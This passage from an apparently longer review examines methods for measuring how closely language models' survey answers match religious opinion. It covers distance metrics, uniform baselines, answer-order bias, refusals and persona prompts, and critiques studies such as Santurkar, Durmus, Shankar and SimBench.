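Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared these approaches on Pew questions, questions from international surveys and ratings of 235 books. Their prompts named a group, such as Democrats or women. Instead of sampling answers separately, they had the model write 30 answers in one reply. They measured the error by total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions across the answer options. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with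 no overlap.

| Source of the distribution | Average TVD from the human answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, stated percentages | 0.229 |
| GPT-4, token probabilities after adjusting the temperature | 0.273 |
| GPT-4, 30 answers in one reply | 0.278 |
| Uniform guess (equal probability for every option) | 0.363 |
| GPT-4, token probabilities | 0.550 |

GPT-4's token probabilities were far less accurate than a guess that ignores the question, but its stated percentages were clearly more accurate. Some of the error for the 30 answers comes from the small sample size, since even 30 draws from the true human distribution would be 0.115 away from it on average. Adjusting the temperature helped GPT-4 a great deal but hardly helped Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta.

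Meister and colleagues also ran a simpler test in which they told models the exact probability that a biased coin would land heads, then asked for a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from those in the prompt. The models came much closer when they stated percentages or produced strings of 30 flips. Their error can't have come from ignorance of the coin's bias, because the prompt specified it.

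Later studies mostly agree. Hu and colleagues found that stated percentages did better than token probabilities for every tuned model they compared, often by a wide margin, so they use token probabilities only for base models. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) also uses stated percentages, on the grounds that token probabilities are usually much more concentrated than human opinion.

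The largest comparison had more mixed results. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) generated 32 million answers from 10 open models using eight methods, and compared them with four surveys of political attitudes. They described individual respondents to the models and averaged the answers within each group. Stated percentages had a lower average TVD than first-token probabilities, by about 0.22 on German votes in 2017 and 0.30 in 2025. On American votes in 2016, the difference was only 0.03 and not statistically significant. The researchers still advise against token probabilities, and found no consistent gain from letting a model reason first.

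However, asking a model for percentages changes the task from answering a question to estimating a share, and a model that gives the right share may be repeating a Pew report from its training data. Meister and colleagues found that models describe a group's opinions more accurately than they reproduce them when generating answers one by one. Somebody who asks a chatbot for a story about a Catholic family, or for its own view of prayer, gets generated text rather than an estimate, so accurate percentages don't show that the model's ordinary replies will reflect the same mix of views.

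For religion, the best method depends on what the researcher wants to learn. A researcher testing whether a model can accurately report what Indonesians believe should ask it for percentages. One studying how it presents religion by default should sample complete replies and classify them afterwards, even though this takes longer. *QSTN* (2025), a software package for giving questionnaires to models, supports all of these methods, so running more than one now takes little extra work.

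### Measuring the distance

Suppose a survey asks, "How important is religion in your life?" Half of respondents answer "very important", 25% "somewhat important", 15% "not too important" and 10% "not at all important". Now compare three sets of model answers:

| | Very | Somewhat | Not too | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Uniform guess | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
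| One-answer model | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Close model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

Santurkar and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance (WD), which is the least work it takes to turn one distribution into the other. Moving a share of 0.10 by one option costs 0.10, and moving it by three options costs 0.30. For options in a fixed order there is a shortcut. Add up each distribution from the first option onward, and sum the gaps between the running totals:

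WD(P, Q) = Σ |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|, for k from 1 to N − 1

Here F_P(k) is the share of people who chose one of the first k options, F_Q(k) is the same total for the model, and N is the number of options. The human running totals are 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90. The largest possible distance is N − 1, when everyone is at one end and the model is at the other, so the representativeness score for one question is:

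representativeness = 1 − WD / (N − 1)

For the uniform guess, whose running totals are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75:

WD = 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.65, and 1 − 0.65/3 = 0.78

For the one-answer model, with totals of 0, 1 and 1:

WD = 0.50 + 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.85, and 1 − 0.85/3 = 0.72

For the close model, with totals of 0.40, 0.70 and 0.88:

WD = 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.17, and 1 − 0.17/3 = 0.94

The advantage of this distance is that it distinguishes a near miss from a bad one. A model that always answered "not at all important" would score 0.28, far below the 0.72 for "somewhat important". Most other distances treat the options as unordered labels. TVD is one of these:

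TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|

By this measure, the model that always answers "somewhat important" is 0.75 away from the humans' answers and the one that always answers "not at all important" is 0.90 away, a much smaller contrast.

Wasserstein distance makes no sense for a question about affiliation, because the options have no natural order. If they are listed as Protestant, Catholic, Jewish and Muslim, the formula penalizes confusing Protestants with Muslims three times as heavily as confusing them with Catholics, and listing the religions alphabetically would change the penalty. Total variation distance (TVD) suits such questions better. Ahnert and colleagues use TVD for votes and Wasserstein distance for ordered scales.

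Shankar and colleagues report representativeness but rely mainly on two other measures that ignore order. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares each distribution with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ p_i log₂(p_i / m_i)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure from information theory. Used directly between people and a model, it becomes infinite whenever the model gives zero probability to an answer that somebody chose. Comparing each side with the average avoids this. The Hellinger distance, H, takes square roots of the probabilities, which gives differences between small shares more influence:

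H(P, Q) = √(1 − Σ √(p_i q_i))

Both run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Some software returns the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is the square root of the JSD, and Shankar and colleagues use both names. For the uniform guess in this example, the divergence is 0.06 and the distance is 0.25.

| | Representativeness | TVD | JSD | Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
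| One-answer model | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Close model | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

All four measures rank the three in the same order here, but the gaps differ in size from one measure to another. The one-answer model is only slightly worse than guessing on representativeness, but its TVD is three times that of guessing.

### What guessing scores

The model scored 0.78 with answers that did not depend on the question, though a reader who saw only that figure would probably think it had done well. On ordered options, a uniform guess never scores below 0.5, even if every respondent gives the same extreme answer, and scores therefore rarely fall in the bottom half of the representativeness scale.

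Hu and colleagues deal with this by building the uniform baseline into their score. If P is the human distribution, Q the model's and U the uniform one, the SimBench score is:

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

A perfect match scores 100 and a uniform guess scores 0. In the example, TVD(P, U) is 0.25, so the results are:

- uniform guess: 100 × (1 − 0.25/0.25) = 0
- one-answer model: 100 × (1 − 0.75/0.25) = −200
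- close model: 100 × (1 − 0.10/0.25) = 60

The one-answer model now does very badly, because it is three times as far from the humans as a guess would be. The close model's 60 means it has removed 60% of the error that a guess would make, which gives a better idea of its performance than 0.94 does.

This formula is undefined when people are evenly divided, since TVD(P, U) is then 0. Hu and colleagues instead divide by the average of TVD(P, U) over all questions in a dataset. If that average were 0.30, the close model would score 67 on this question and the uniform guess 17, although guessing would still average 0 over the dataset, so scores on single questions need careful interpretation. The best of the 45 models they tested averaged about 41.

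The correction works with Wasserstein distance as well as TVD. The score is 100 × (1 − the model's distance / the uniform guess's distance). The uniform guess scores 0, the one-answer model scores 100 × (1 − 0.85/0.65) = −31, and the close model scores 74. This score takes the order of the answer options into account and shows how much better or worse a model does than guessing, so it is a sensible choice for questions about how often people pray or how important religion is to them.

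The baseline matters most when researchers compare groups. Suppose one group is divided over the importance of religion, with shares of 0.30, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20 across the four answers, while a devout group's shares are 0.80, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03. A uniform guess scores 0.94 for representativeness on the divided group and 0.60 on the devout one. The guess contains no information about either group, but comparing the two scores without a baseline would make the model look biased toward the less religious one.

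Santurkar and colleagues reported that base models matched the opinions of Protestants and Catholics better than those of other religious groups, and suggested that this might be because of who writes on the internet. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that, in the same survey data, Protestants and Catholics are the religious groups whose answers are closest to uniform. A model that spreads its answers evenly would therefore appear to match them best, whatever it had learned from its training text.

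Comparisons between topics need the same caution. A uniform guess has a representativeness of 1 on a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, but 0.60 on one where 90% say yes, as they might to a question about God in a religious country. A model can therefore score lower on religion than on politics just because people agree more about religion. To rule this out, a researcher has to report the score of a uniform guess on each set of questions.

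### Option order, answer format and forced choice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large official survey of US households, to 43 models. The questions covered plain facts such as sex, health insurance and whether the person had given birth in the past year. All the models were biased toward particular answer letters, most visibly A. The researchers measured the bias toward A as the probability of choosing A, averaged over different orders of the options, minus 1/k, the probability that an unbiased model would give A with k options. Models with a few billion parameters or fewer had the strongest bias, and some answered A almost regardless of what it stood for.

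The researchers then averaged each model's answers over many orders of the options, so that every answer appeared under every letter. With the letter bias gone, the base models had almost no opinion left. To see how evenly a distribution is spread, one can use its normalised entropy:

entropy = −Σ p_i log p_i / log N

This entropy is 1 for a uniform distribution and 0 when all the probability is on one option. The human answers in the example above have an entropy of 0.87. Base models had an entropy close to 1 on every question, including the one about giving birth, to which most people answer no. The entropy of tuned models varied more, but their answers were not reliably closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

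The study's results show that a score from a single order of options may mostly measure a model's preference for certain letters. They don't prove that models know nothing about populations, because the study asked models about attributes they don't have, such as sex and health insurance, and used token probabilities, the method on which tuned models do worst.

The direction of the bias also varies. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) tested models answering as liberals and conservatives, and found that they favoured options later in the list. Reversing the response scale moved the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a question with four options this is 0.6 of a step, nearly as much as the distance between the humans and the uniform guess in the worked example. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) found that reordering the options moved the answers of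 an older model, Llama 2 7B, by 24.9 points on that study's scale, while typing errors in the question moved them by no more than 2.3.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) compared the shifts caused by answer format with real differences between countries. They gave 180 questions from international surveys to five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They varied whether the options ran from "very important" down or from "not at all important" up, and whether the model had to reply with a number or with the words of the option. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their method understates the shift, because with equal numbers of answers in each format, the formula gives only half the difference between the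 two averages.

For religion, 0.114 may be too low a threshold, because countries probably differ more on the importance of religion than on the average survey question. A shift of this size would therefore not make an answer typical of Indonesia look Japanese. But it could easily change which of two similar countries a model seems to resemble, and many published claims are of that kind.

Leaving out a neutral option can lead a model to express an opinion it otherwise wouldn't. Earlier research forced GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison with a scale that included "no preference", and GPT-4o chose that option every time. Without it, a ranking of countries appeared again. Forcing a model to say whether Muslims or Hindus are more tolerant carries the same risk. The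 forced answer may still matter because it can reveal a tendency that appears in other settings, but it isn't evidence that the model would volunteer the view.

Sensitivity to format also depends on how researchers collect the answers. Ahnert and colleagues reversed the options and switched between letters and full text, then measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, kappa was 0.27 with first-token probabilities, 0.60 with stated percentages and 0.74 when the software restricted replies to the valid options. Most of these experiments used models that are now between one and three years old, so the effects may have changed in size, and a new study has to measure them again for its own models.

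### Refusals

Santurkar and colleagues leave refusals out of the distance, because "refused" has no place on a scale from "very" to "not at all", and compute the probability of refusing separately for models and people. Tuned models refused as little as 1–2% of the time, even though developers encourage them not to take sides on contentious issues. The multiple-choice format probably accounts for part of this, since it leaves little room to give reasons for refusing.

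When a model answers in free text, its score can depend heavily on how the researcher treats refusals. Suppose a model declines to answer the question about the importance of religion in 70% of samples, and its answers in the other 30% match those of the close model above. If the researcher drops the refusals, the SimBench score is 60. If the researcher counts refusal as a fifth answer that no human gave, the TVD rises to 0.70 and the score falls to 100 × (1 − 0.70/0.25) = −180.

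Both figures are correct, but the 60 covers only the replies in which the model gives an answer, while the −180 covers all its replies. A chatbot that says it has no religion is telling the truth, so it would be strange to count that reply as a failure to represent Americans. The clearest solution is to publish the refusal rate beside the score. Ahnert and colleagues also excluded from their group comparisons any combination of model and method with more than 10% invalid answers.

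### Checks that make a score easier to trust

Reversing the order of the options for half the samples, as *Beyond Marginal Distributions* does, cancels a simple preference for early or late options, but the combined answers may still not reflect an opinion. If a model always picks the first option it sees, half its answers will be "very important" and half "not at all important". Its representativeness in the worked example is then 0.78, the same as for a uniform guess. Researchers therefore also need to report how often the model gives the same answer in both orders, which would be zero for this model.

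Interpreting a score requires an upper reference point as well as a baseline. Santurkar and colleagues scored 60 groups of Americans against the whole population, and even the least typical group matched it better than any of the nine models did. Ahnert and colleagues repeatedly drew a third of the survey respondents to measure how well a sample of real people predicts the rest. This limit can be low for a small faith. If the true answers of American Hindus were those in the worked example, a model that gave exactly the true shares would still typically score just under 80 on the SimBench scale, because a Pew sample of about 330 Hindus has random error. A score of 75 for Hindus could then be close to the best achievable.

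A uniform guess is also an easy baseline to beat. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, used harder ones in a study of 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions about their work. They had 37 language models answer as these people and scored the results on how well they preserved the patterns in the real data, including the correlations between answers. The best model scored 0.81, a statistical formula fitted to other employees' answers scored 0.82, and the real answers of the same people scored 0.89. This approach would transfer easily to religion. A model's answers as American Catholics should at least be closer to Catholics' real answers than the published figures for Americans in general are.

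Even with these checks, a researcher could try several prompts and publish the most striking result. Khan and colleagues recommend registering the design in advance, as many psychologists now do, and having someone try to overturn the finding with small changes to the method. For a test on religion, the plan would have to specify the questions, the order and wording of the options, how answers are obtained, how refusals are treated and the distance formula, because each can change the score by more than the difference between two religious groups.

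## How closely models' own answers match public religious opinion

When a prompt describes no respondent or names only a country, a model's answers to survey questions usually come fairly close to the public's on average, but they can be far off on single questions about belief. Across 12 Asian countries and territories, two commercial models scored about 90 out of 100 for representativeness on religious questions. But on a question about life after death, three small models gave "yes" a probability of about 14%, while about 80% of Americans say yes.

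### American religious groups

Santurkar and colleagues compared their nine models with 12 religious categories of Americans. The table gives representativeness scores for three OpenAI models: the small base model ada and two much larger tuned ones.

| Group | ada | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protestant | 0.820 | 0.755 | 0.694 |
| Catholic | 0.823 | 0.759 | 0.701 |
| Orthodox | 0.781 | 0.731 | 0.692 |
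| Muslim | 0.792 | 0.729 | 0.696 |
| Hindu | 0.789 | 0.728 | 0.706 |
| Buddhist | 0.783 | 0.746 | 0.709 |
| Agnostic | 0.794 | 0.770 | 0.716 |
| Nothing in particular | 0.824 | 0.765 | 0.699 |

Scores vary more between models than between religious groups. For Protestants, ada scores 0.126 higher than text-davinci-003, while the gap between a single model's highest and lowest scores across groups is at most 0.043. On a question with four options, a gap of 0.043 equals moving 13% of the answers by one option. Ada scores highest of the nine models for most religious groups, though it has only 350 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the largest models have more than 170 billion. This is probably because ada's answers are spread almost evenly across the options, as is typical of base models.

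Santurkar and colleagues concluded that OpenAI's tuned models fit non-religious people better, and Buddhists, Muslims and Hindus worse. This holds for text-davinci-002, but text-davinci-003 fits Buddhists and Hindus slightly better than Protestants and Catholics. They also listed frequent worshippers among the groups that every model fits poorly. However, ada fits people who attend services more than once a week (0.816) about as well as people who never attend (0.815). The model text-davinci-002 does fit the frequent attenders worse, with a score of 0.750 compared with 0.768 for people who never attend.

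A bigger limitation is that only 12 of the 1,498 questions were about religion. One of them asked whether a decline in the share of Americans who belong to an organised religion is good or bad for society. The other 1,486 questions covered subjects such as guns, privacy, food and driverless cars, so a model's score for Protestants mostly reflects how well it matches their opinions on those subjects. On the religion questions, both text-davinci models came closest to conservatives, although they leaned liberal overall. Twelve questions are too few to establish much, but the result is a reason not to infer a model's answers on religion from its political leaning.

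### Whole countries

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the method from American groups to whole countries. The researchers, who worked at Anthropic, gave one of the company's models 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey, some of them on religion. When the prompt named no country, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. Most of the model's training text was in English, and the people who rated its answers during tuning were mainly North Americans.

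The researchers then began each prompt with "How would someone from [country X] respond to this question?" This worked well on average. When the prompt named China or Russia, the model's answers became most similar to those of people in that country.

When the question was whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, however, naming Russia in the prompt replaced one large error with another. About 31% of both Russians and Americans said it is unacceptable. With no country in the prompt, the model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% and gave "depends on the situation" 67.3%. When the prompt named Russia, the probability of "unacceptable" rose to 73.9%, going from 30 points too low to 43 points too high. The model gave "acceptable" only 0.5%, though 42.1% of Russians chose it.

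The model's written answer cited conservative Russian family values and Orthodox Christian morality. In effect, the model had predicted Russians' opinions from the teaching of their main church, which many Russians do not share. A model's average score over thousands of questions can improve while errors of this kind get worse. These errors may be most common where a religion has a well-known official position.

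### Twelve countries and territories in Asia

In a study mainly about religion, Shankar and colleagues tested five models against Pew's surveys of India, East Asia, and South and Southeast Asia. Two were commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-Mini and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash. The other three were open models, Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion).

GPT-4o-Mini had a representativeness of 95.2% on non-religious questions and 90.2% on religious ones, so its shortfall from a perfect match was about twice as large on religious questions (9.8 points, compared with 4.8). Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 94.6% on non-religious questions and 89.9% on religious ones. Shankar and colleagues concluded that models generally match public opinion on broad social issues but consistently fail to represent religious views.

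Other results in the paper make this conclusion much less secure. Shankar and colleagues also divided the questions into four categories:

| Questions about | GPT-4o-Mini | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Government and politics | 95.2% | 94.6% |
| Other non-religious subjects | 92.8% | 89.5% |
| Demographics, such as age and income | 88.8% | 90.8% |
| Religion | 90.2% | 89.9% |

Religion is not the lowest-scoring category for either model, although the text describes it that way. GPT-4o-Mini scores lower on demographics, and Gemini-2.5-Flash scores lower on other non-religious subjects. The "non-religious" scores in the headline comparison are also identical to the scores for government and politics. They can't be averages over all the non-religious questions, because government and politics is the highest-scoring of the three non-religious categories and an average would be lower. The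 figures therefore support a comparison between religion and politics. If religion is compared with other non-religious subjects instead, the gap shrinks to 2.6 points for GPT-4o-Mini, and Gemini-2.5-Flash scores 0.4 points higher on religion.

The study's two main measures, the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance (lower is better for both), show no such drop. GPT-4o-Mini did about as well on religious questions as on non-religious ones, with a divergence 0.004 lower and a Hellinger distance 0.008 higher. Gemini-2.5-Flash did slightly better on religious questions, with a divergence 0.018 lower and a Hellinger distance 0.019 lower.

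The measures could disagree because the questions have different numbers of options. Suppose a model puts 10% of its probability on the wrong one of two neighbouring answers. This lowers representativeness by 0.10/3, or about 0.03, on a four-option scale and by 0.10 on a yes-or-no question, though the total variation distance is 0.10 in both cases. If religious questions have fewer options than political ones on average, they will score lower on representativeness even when the model is equally accurate. Shankar and colleagues also give no uniform baseline for either set of questions, so part of the gap may arise because people agree more about religion than about politics.

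The 90% scores may also have more to do with attitudes toward religion in public life than with what people in Asia believe and practise, because questions counted as religious only if they contained the word "religion" or "religious". In a survey about religion, this rule misses many relevant questions. A question on whether karma exists, or whether the Ganges can purify, would count as non-religious unless it included one of those words. A question on whether religious leaders should take part in politics would count as religious.

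### An impossible pair of scores

The figures for the open models raise a different difficulty because they seem to conflict. For Llama 3.2 in Taiwan, the paper gives a representativeness of 0.95, which is nearly perfect, but a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.88 for English prompts and 0.81 for Chinese ones, which is close to the worst possible.

Both scores can't describe the same ordinary survey questions. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is never larger than the total variation distance. A divergence of 0.88 therefore means that at least 88% of the model's probability would have to move to a different answer to match the Taiwanese public. Each share has to move by at least one option, so the Wasserstein distance is also at least 0.88. For questions with N ordered options:

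representativeness ≤ 1 − 0.88 / (N − 1)

With four options, the highest possible score is 0.71. A score of 0.95 would require questions with about 19 options each. If the 0.88 is really the square root of the divergence, the questions would still need about 17 options.

The two figures most likely come from different questions. Shankar and colleagues report that the open models scored above 0.91 on non-religious prompts, and they present the divergences in their language comparison as results for religious items. If so, Llama 3.2 matched the Taiwanese public very well on other subjects and hardly at all on religion, which would support their conclusion more strongly than any of the commercial models' scores. But a one-billion-parameter model would also have matched public opinion on non-religious subjects better than Gemini-2.5-Flash did on politics, which is hard to believe given how strongly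 such small models tend to favour particular answer letters. It is safer not to rely on either figure until someone reruns the test.

The researchers have published their code, so rerunning the test is fairly easy for any model whose developer lets outsiders see token probabilities. Newer models would be worth testing because they may give quite different answers. GPT-4o-Mini dates from 2024 and Gemini-2.5-Flash from 2025, and their developers have since released several generations of stronger models.

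Shankar and colleagues also write that models misrepresent religious minorities in particular. The evidence for that claim comes from separate stereotype tests, because their survey scores compare each model with a country's whole population.

### Prompts in local languages

Durmus and colleagues found in 2023 that translating their questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish didn't bring a model's answers closer to those of people in the countries where those languages are spoken. Translation might have helped because more of the Korean text in a model's training data, for example, comes from people in Korea. But when the questions were in Russian, the model's answers were still closer to those of Americans and Canadians than to those of Russians.

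Shankar and colleagues used 11 local languages and found some improvement. They give detailed results for three combinations of model and place:

| Model | Place and language | Jensen-Shannon divergence, English → local | Hellinger distance, English → local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Sri Lanka, Sinhala | 0.47 → 0.32 | 0.49 → 0.47 |
| Mistral | South Korea, Korean | 0.53 → 0.48 | 0.48 → 0.48 |
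| Llama 3.2 | Taiwan, Chinese | 0.88 → 0.81 | 0.86 → 0.86 |

Using the local language reduced error in all three cases by the first measure, including by about a third for Gemma 3 in Sri Lanka, but made almost no difference by the second. Three cases are weak evidence for a general rule, since five models and 12 places allow 60 combinations. The paper describes the benefit as consistent in its results section but mentions in its discussion that gaps sometimes grow in local languages.

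The commercial models also moved closer to the survey answers on religion when the researchers began a prompt with "You are a citizen of" and the country's name. Both remedies suggest that the models contain some information about local opinion that they don't use by default. Given the Russian example, though, it would be sensible to check individual questions before trusting the average.

Translation is another source of error. Pew interviewed people in their own languages, but the public data that Shankar and colleagues used includes the questions only in English. They hired translators, about 70% of them native speakers, to translate the questions back into the local languages, so the wording probably differs from what respondents heard.

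The World Values Survey avoids part of this problem. According to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, the survey's organisers translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of a country's people speak as their first language. The latest wave covers 66 countries and regions in more than 50 languages, so researchers can give a model the translations prepared for respondents.

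In countries with several languages, it is also unclear whom the model should match. Most Sri Lankans are Buddhists who speak Sinhala, while most Tamil speakers there are Hindu, Muslim or Christian. A model that answered Tamil prompts as Tamil speakers do would be more accurate for the people likely to use that language, but would score worse against the national figures. The fairer comparison is with respondents who took the survey in Tamil. The same applies in India, where Pew's interviewers used 17 languages but Shankar and colleagues prompted the models only in English and Hindi.

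### Finding the people a model resembles

The same team had earlier tried a different approach with the same surveys. Shankar, S P and colleagues (2025), in *Sometimes the Model doth preach*, looked for the individual respondents whose answers were most like a model's. They tested ten open models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, five of them tuned and five not. For each question they took the model's most likely answer, repeating the question in several paraphrases and keeping the answer that came up most often. They then calculated the Hamming distance between the model and every respondent:

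distance = questions answered differently / all questions

If a model and a respondent disagree on 30 of 100 questions, the distance between them is 0.30. The researchers selected the respondents closest to the model: 1,000 of almost 30,000 in India, and 100 in each of the other places. They then recorded the most common religion, age, sex and other traits among them.

Nearly all the models' answers were closest to those of respondents with the same profile. In India, this was a married Hindu man aged 35 to 44 from the rural north, with a high-school education. The closest respondents were mostly Muslim in Indonesia and Malaysia, and mostly Buddhist in Japan, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Vietnam. Shankar and colleagues saw a risk that models would promote the outlook of one dominant group in each country.

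The Indian result is weaker evidence of this than it seems. About four in five Indians are Hindu, so 1,000 respondents picked at random would also be mostly Hindu. The researchers note that the profiles reflect who took part in the surveys, and that the models resembled women in Vietnam because more women than men had answered there. Even random answers have a closest 100 respondents, so a profile means little unless the distances are clearly shorter than those for random answers. The Hamming distance, like total variation distance, also ignores the order of the answer options.

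In South Korea, the respondents whose answers were closest to the models' were mostly Buddhists, although most South Koreans in the survey reported no religion. Population size can't explain this match. The models may give somewhat more religious answers than the typical South Korean, or they may associate East Asia with Buddhism. The closest respondents' profile alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but in either case a model's answers would fail to reflect the country's non-religious majority.

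### Whether models lean secular or devout

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Spiritual Values and Biases of Large Language Models*, expected chatbots to sound secular. This was reasonable, since developers train chatbots not to take sides and much of the training text comes from the internet. In 2024 they gave two questionnaires to GPT-4 Turbo and more than a dozen open models. One was Pew's religious typology, which uses 16 questions to place Americans in one of seven groups, from "Sunday Stalwarts" to "Solidly Secular". The other, from a website, asks respondents whether they agree or disagree with 133 statements and places them on ten scales, including one from atheistic to religious.

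Most of the models were somewhat or highly religious on Pew's typology, and only one was Solidly Secular. On the website's test, most were neutral or leaned religious. The two tests gave moderately similar rankings of how religious the models were, which Liu and colleagues took as a sign that their method was robust.

Both results call for some caution. Five of Pew's seven groups are at least somewhat religious, so most models would land in one of those five even if assigned at random. If a questionnaire tends to list the more religious answers first, a model that favours the letter A will also look devout, possibly on two different tests. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the typology includes questions about behaviour, such as attendance at religious services, which a model can answer only hypothetically.

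More recent evidence suggests the opposite. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of three small tuned models (Llama 3 8B and two versions of Gemma 2) with responses to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Of the 95 questions used, 42 were about religion. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −1 to +1, where +1 means full agreement with a belief.

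| Question | Models | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Is there life after death? | −0.73 | +0.61 |
| Belief in God | +0.03 | +0.58 |

For a yes-or-no question, the score is the share of "yes" minus the share of "no", so it is easy to turn back into a percentage:

share of "yes" = (1 + score) / 2

The figures for belief in an afterlife are about 14% for the models and 80% for Americans. Very few groups of Americans can be as doubtful about an afterlife as these models were. The models were close to neutral on God, while Americans clearly leaned toward belief. Kim and colleagues conclude from further comparisons that safety tuning appears to lower the spiritual belief that models express.

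The prompt may explain part of the gap on life after death. It told the models they could choose "the neutral option" if they had reservations about answering, but the only options for this question were yes and no. A model with a strong tendency to avoid claims about its own beliefs may have chosen "no" as the closest thing to a refusal. The researchers also read the answers from token probabilities, which in tuned models are usually more extreme than human opinion. Adding a "not sure" option and asking the question with the options in both orders would show how much of the 66-point gap remains.

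Both studies tested Llama 3. Liu and colleagues' typology test placed it in one of the highly religious groups. Kim and colleagues report an average score of −0.73 for their three models on life after death. No model can score below −1, so if the three count equally, Llama 3 scored at most −0.19, which means it gave "no" a higher probability than "yes". The same family of models therefore appears highly religious on a 16-question typology but sceptical on a direct question about the afterlife. A researcher who used only one of these tests would have reported a clear leaning towards or away from religion, depending on the test.

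## Asking models to answer as members of a religion

In a persona prompt, a researcher tells a model whom to answer for, such as American Muslims or a 40-year-old Catholic woman who attends Mass weekly. Researchers and companies use the replies to test questionnaires, estimate what a group thinks, and sometimes replace human respondents. When Durmus and colleagues named Russia in a prompt, their model attributed the Orthodox Church's position on sex outside marriage to far more Russians than hold it. Naming a religion could easily have the same effect.

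### What the personas have to reproduce

If 60% of people in one religious group pray daily and 40% do in another group of equal size, the figure for everyone is 50%. A good set of personas would reproduce each group's average, and therefore the 20-point gap between the groups, as well as the mix of people within each group.

Suppose 60% of one religious group and 40% of another pray daily, and the overall rate is 50%. A model can match the overall rate and still misrepresent both groups. If half the personas in each group pray daily, the model misses the difference between the groups. If everyone in the first group prays daily and nobody in the second does, the model correctly identifies the more prayerful group but leaves out the 40% of the first group who don't pray daily and the 40% of the second who do. Comparing only the overall rates would detect neither error.

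### Religious groups in SimBench

SimBench is the largest test of personas that covers religion. Hu and colleagues assembled it from 20 existing datasets, including opinion surveys, personality tests, moral dilemmas and choices between gambles. One part has 7,167 test cases, each about a broad population, such as Americans who do paid tasks online. The second part has 6,343 cases, each about people who share one further trait, such as an age band or a religion. The cases in the second part come from five large surveys, with at least 300 respondents in every group.

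Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the 45 models, with 40.8 out of 100, where 0 is the score of a uniform guess. Ten models scored below 0. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet put about 19% of its probability on the wrong answers, compared with 35% for a uniform guess.

Hu and colleagues then compared a model's score for a group with its score for the general population on the same question. Every model in this comparison did worse on groups, and the loss depended heavily on the trait:

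| Trait that defines the group | Change in SimBench score |
|---|---|
| Religiosity or practice | −9.91 |
| Political affiliation or ideology | −4.97 |
| Religious affiliation | −4.83 |
| Income or social standing | −4.51 |
| Education | −2.55 |
| Age | −1.50 |
| Gender | −1.24 |

The models' loss was therefore about twice as large on questions about how religious people are as on questions about which religion they belong to. The 95% margin of error is about 1.6 points for religiosity and 1.2 for affiliation, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A uniform guess misplaces about 36% of the probability on these questions, so a loss of 9.91 points means that only about 3.6 percentage points more probability went to wrong answers.

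Hu and colleagues also picked questions on which groups differ strongly, and they regard the losses as an upper bound. On an ordinary survey question, describing a group as very religious would probably cause a smaller loss.

The ranking of traits doesn't show what the models got wrong, because religiosity would look difficult whether they ignored it or exaggerated its effect. Suppose 50% of a country's people agree with a statement, as do 80% of its frequent worshippers and 53% of its women. A model that ignored the description and always answered 50% would be off by 30 points for the worshippers but only 3 for the women. A model that exaggerated the effect of frequent worship might answer 100% for the worshippers and be off by 20 points.

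All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may score higher. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning on which models have kept improving. More time to reason did not help, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 39.5 when it could reason at length before answering, slightly lower than when it could not.

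### Where people agree and where they are divided

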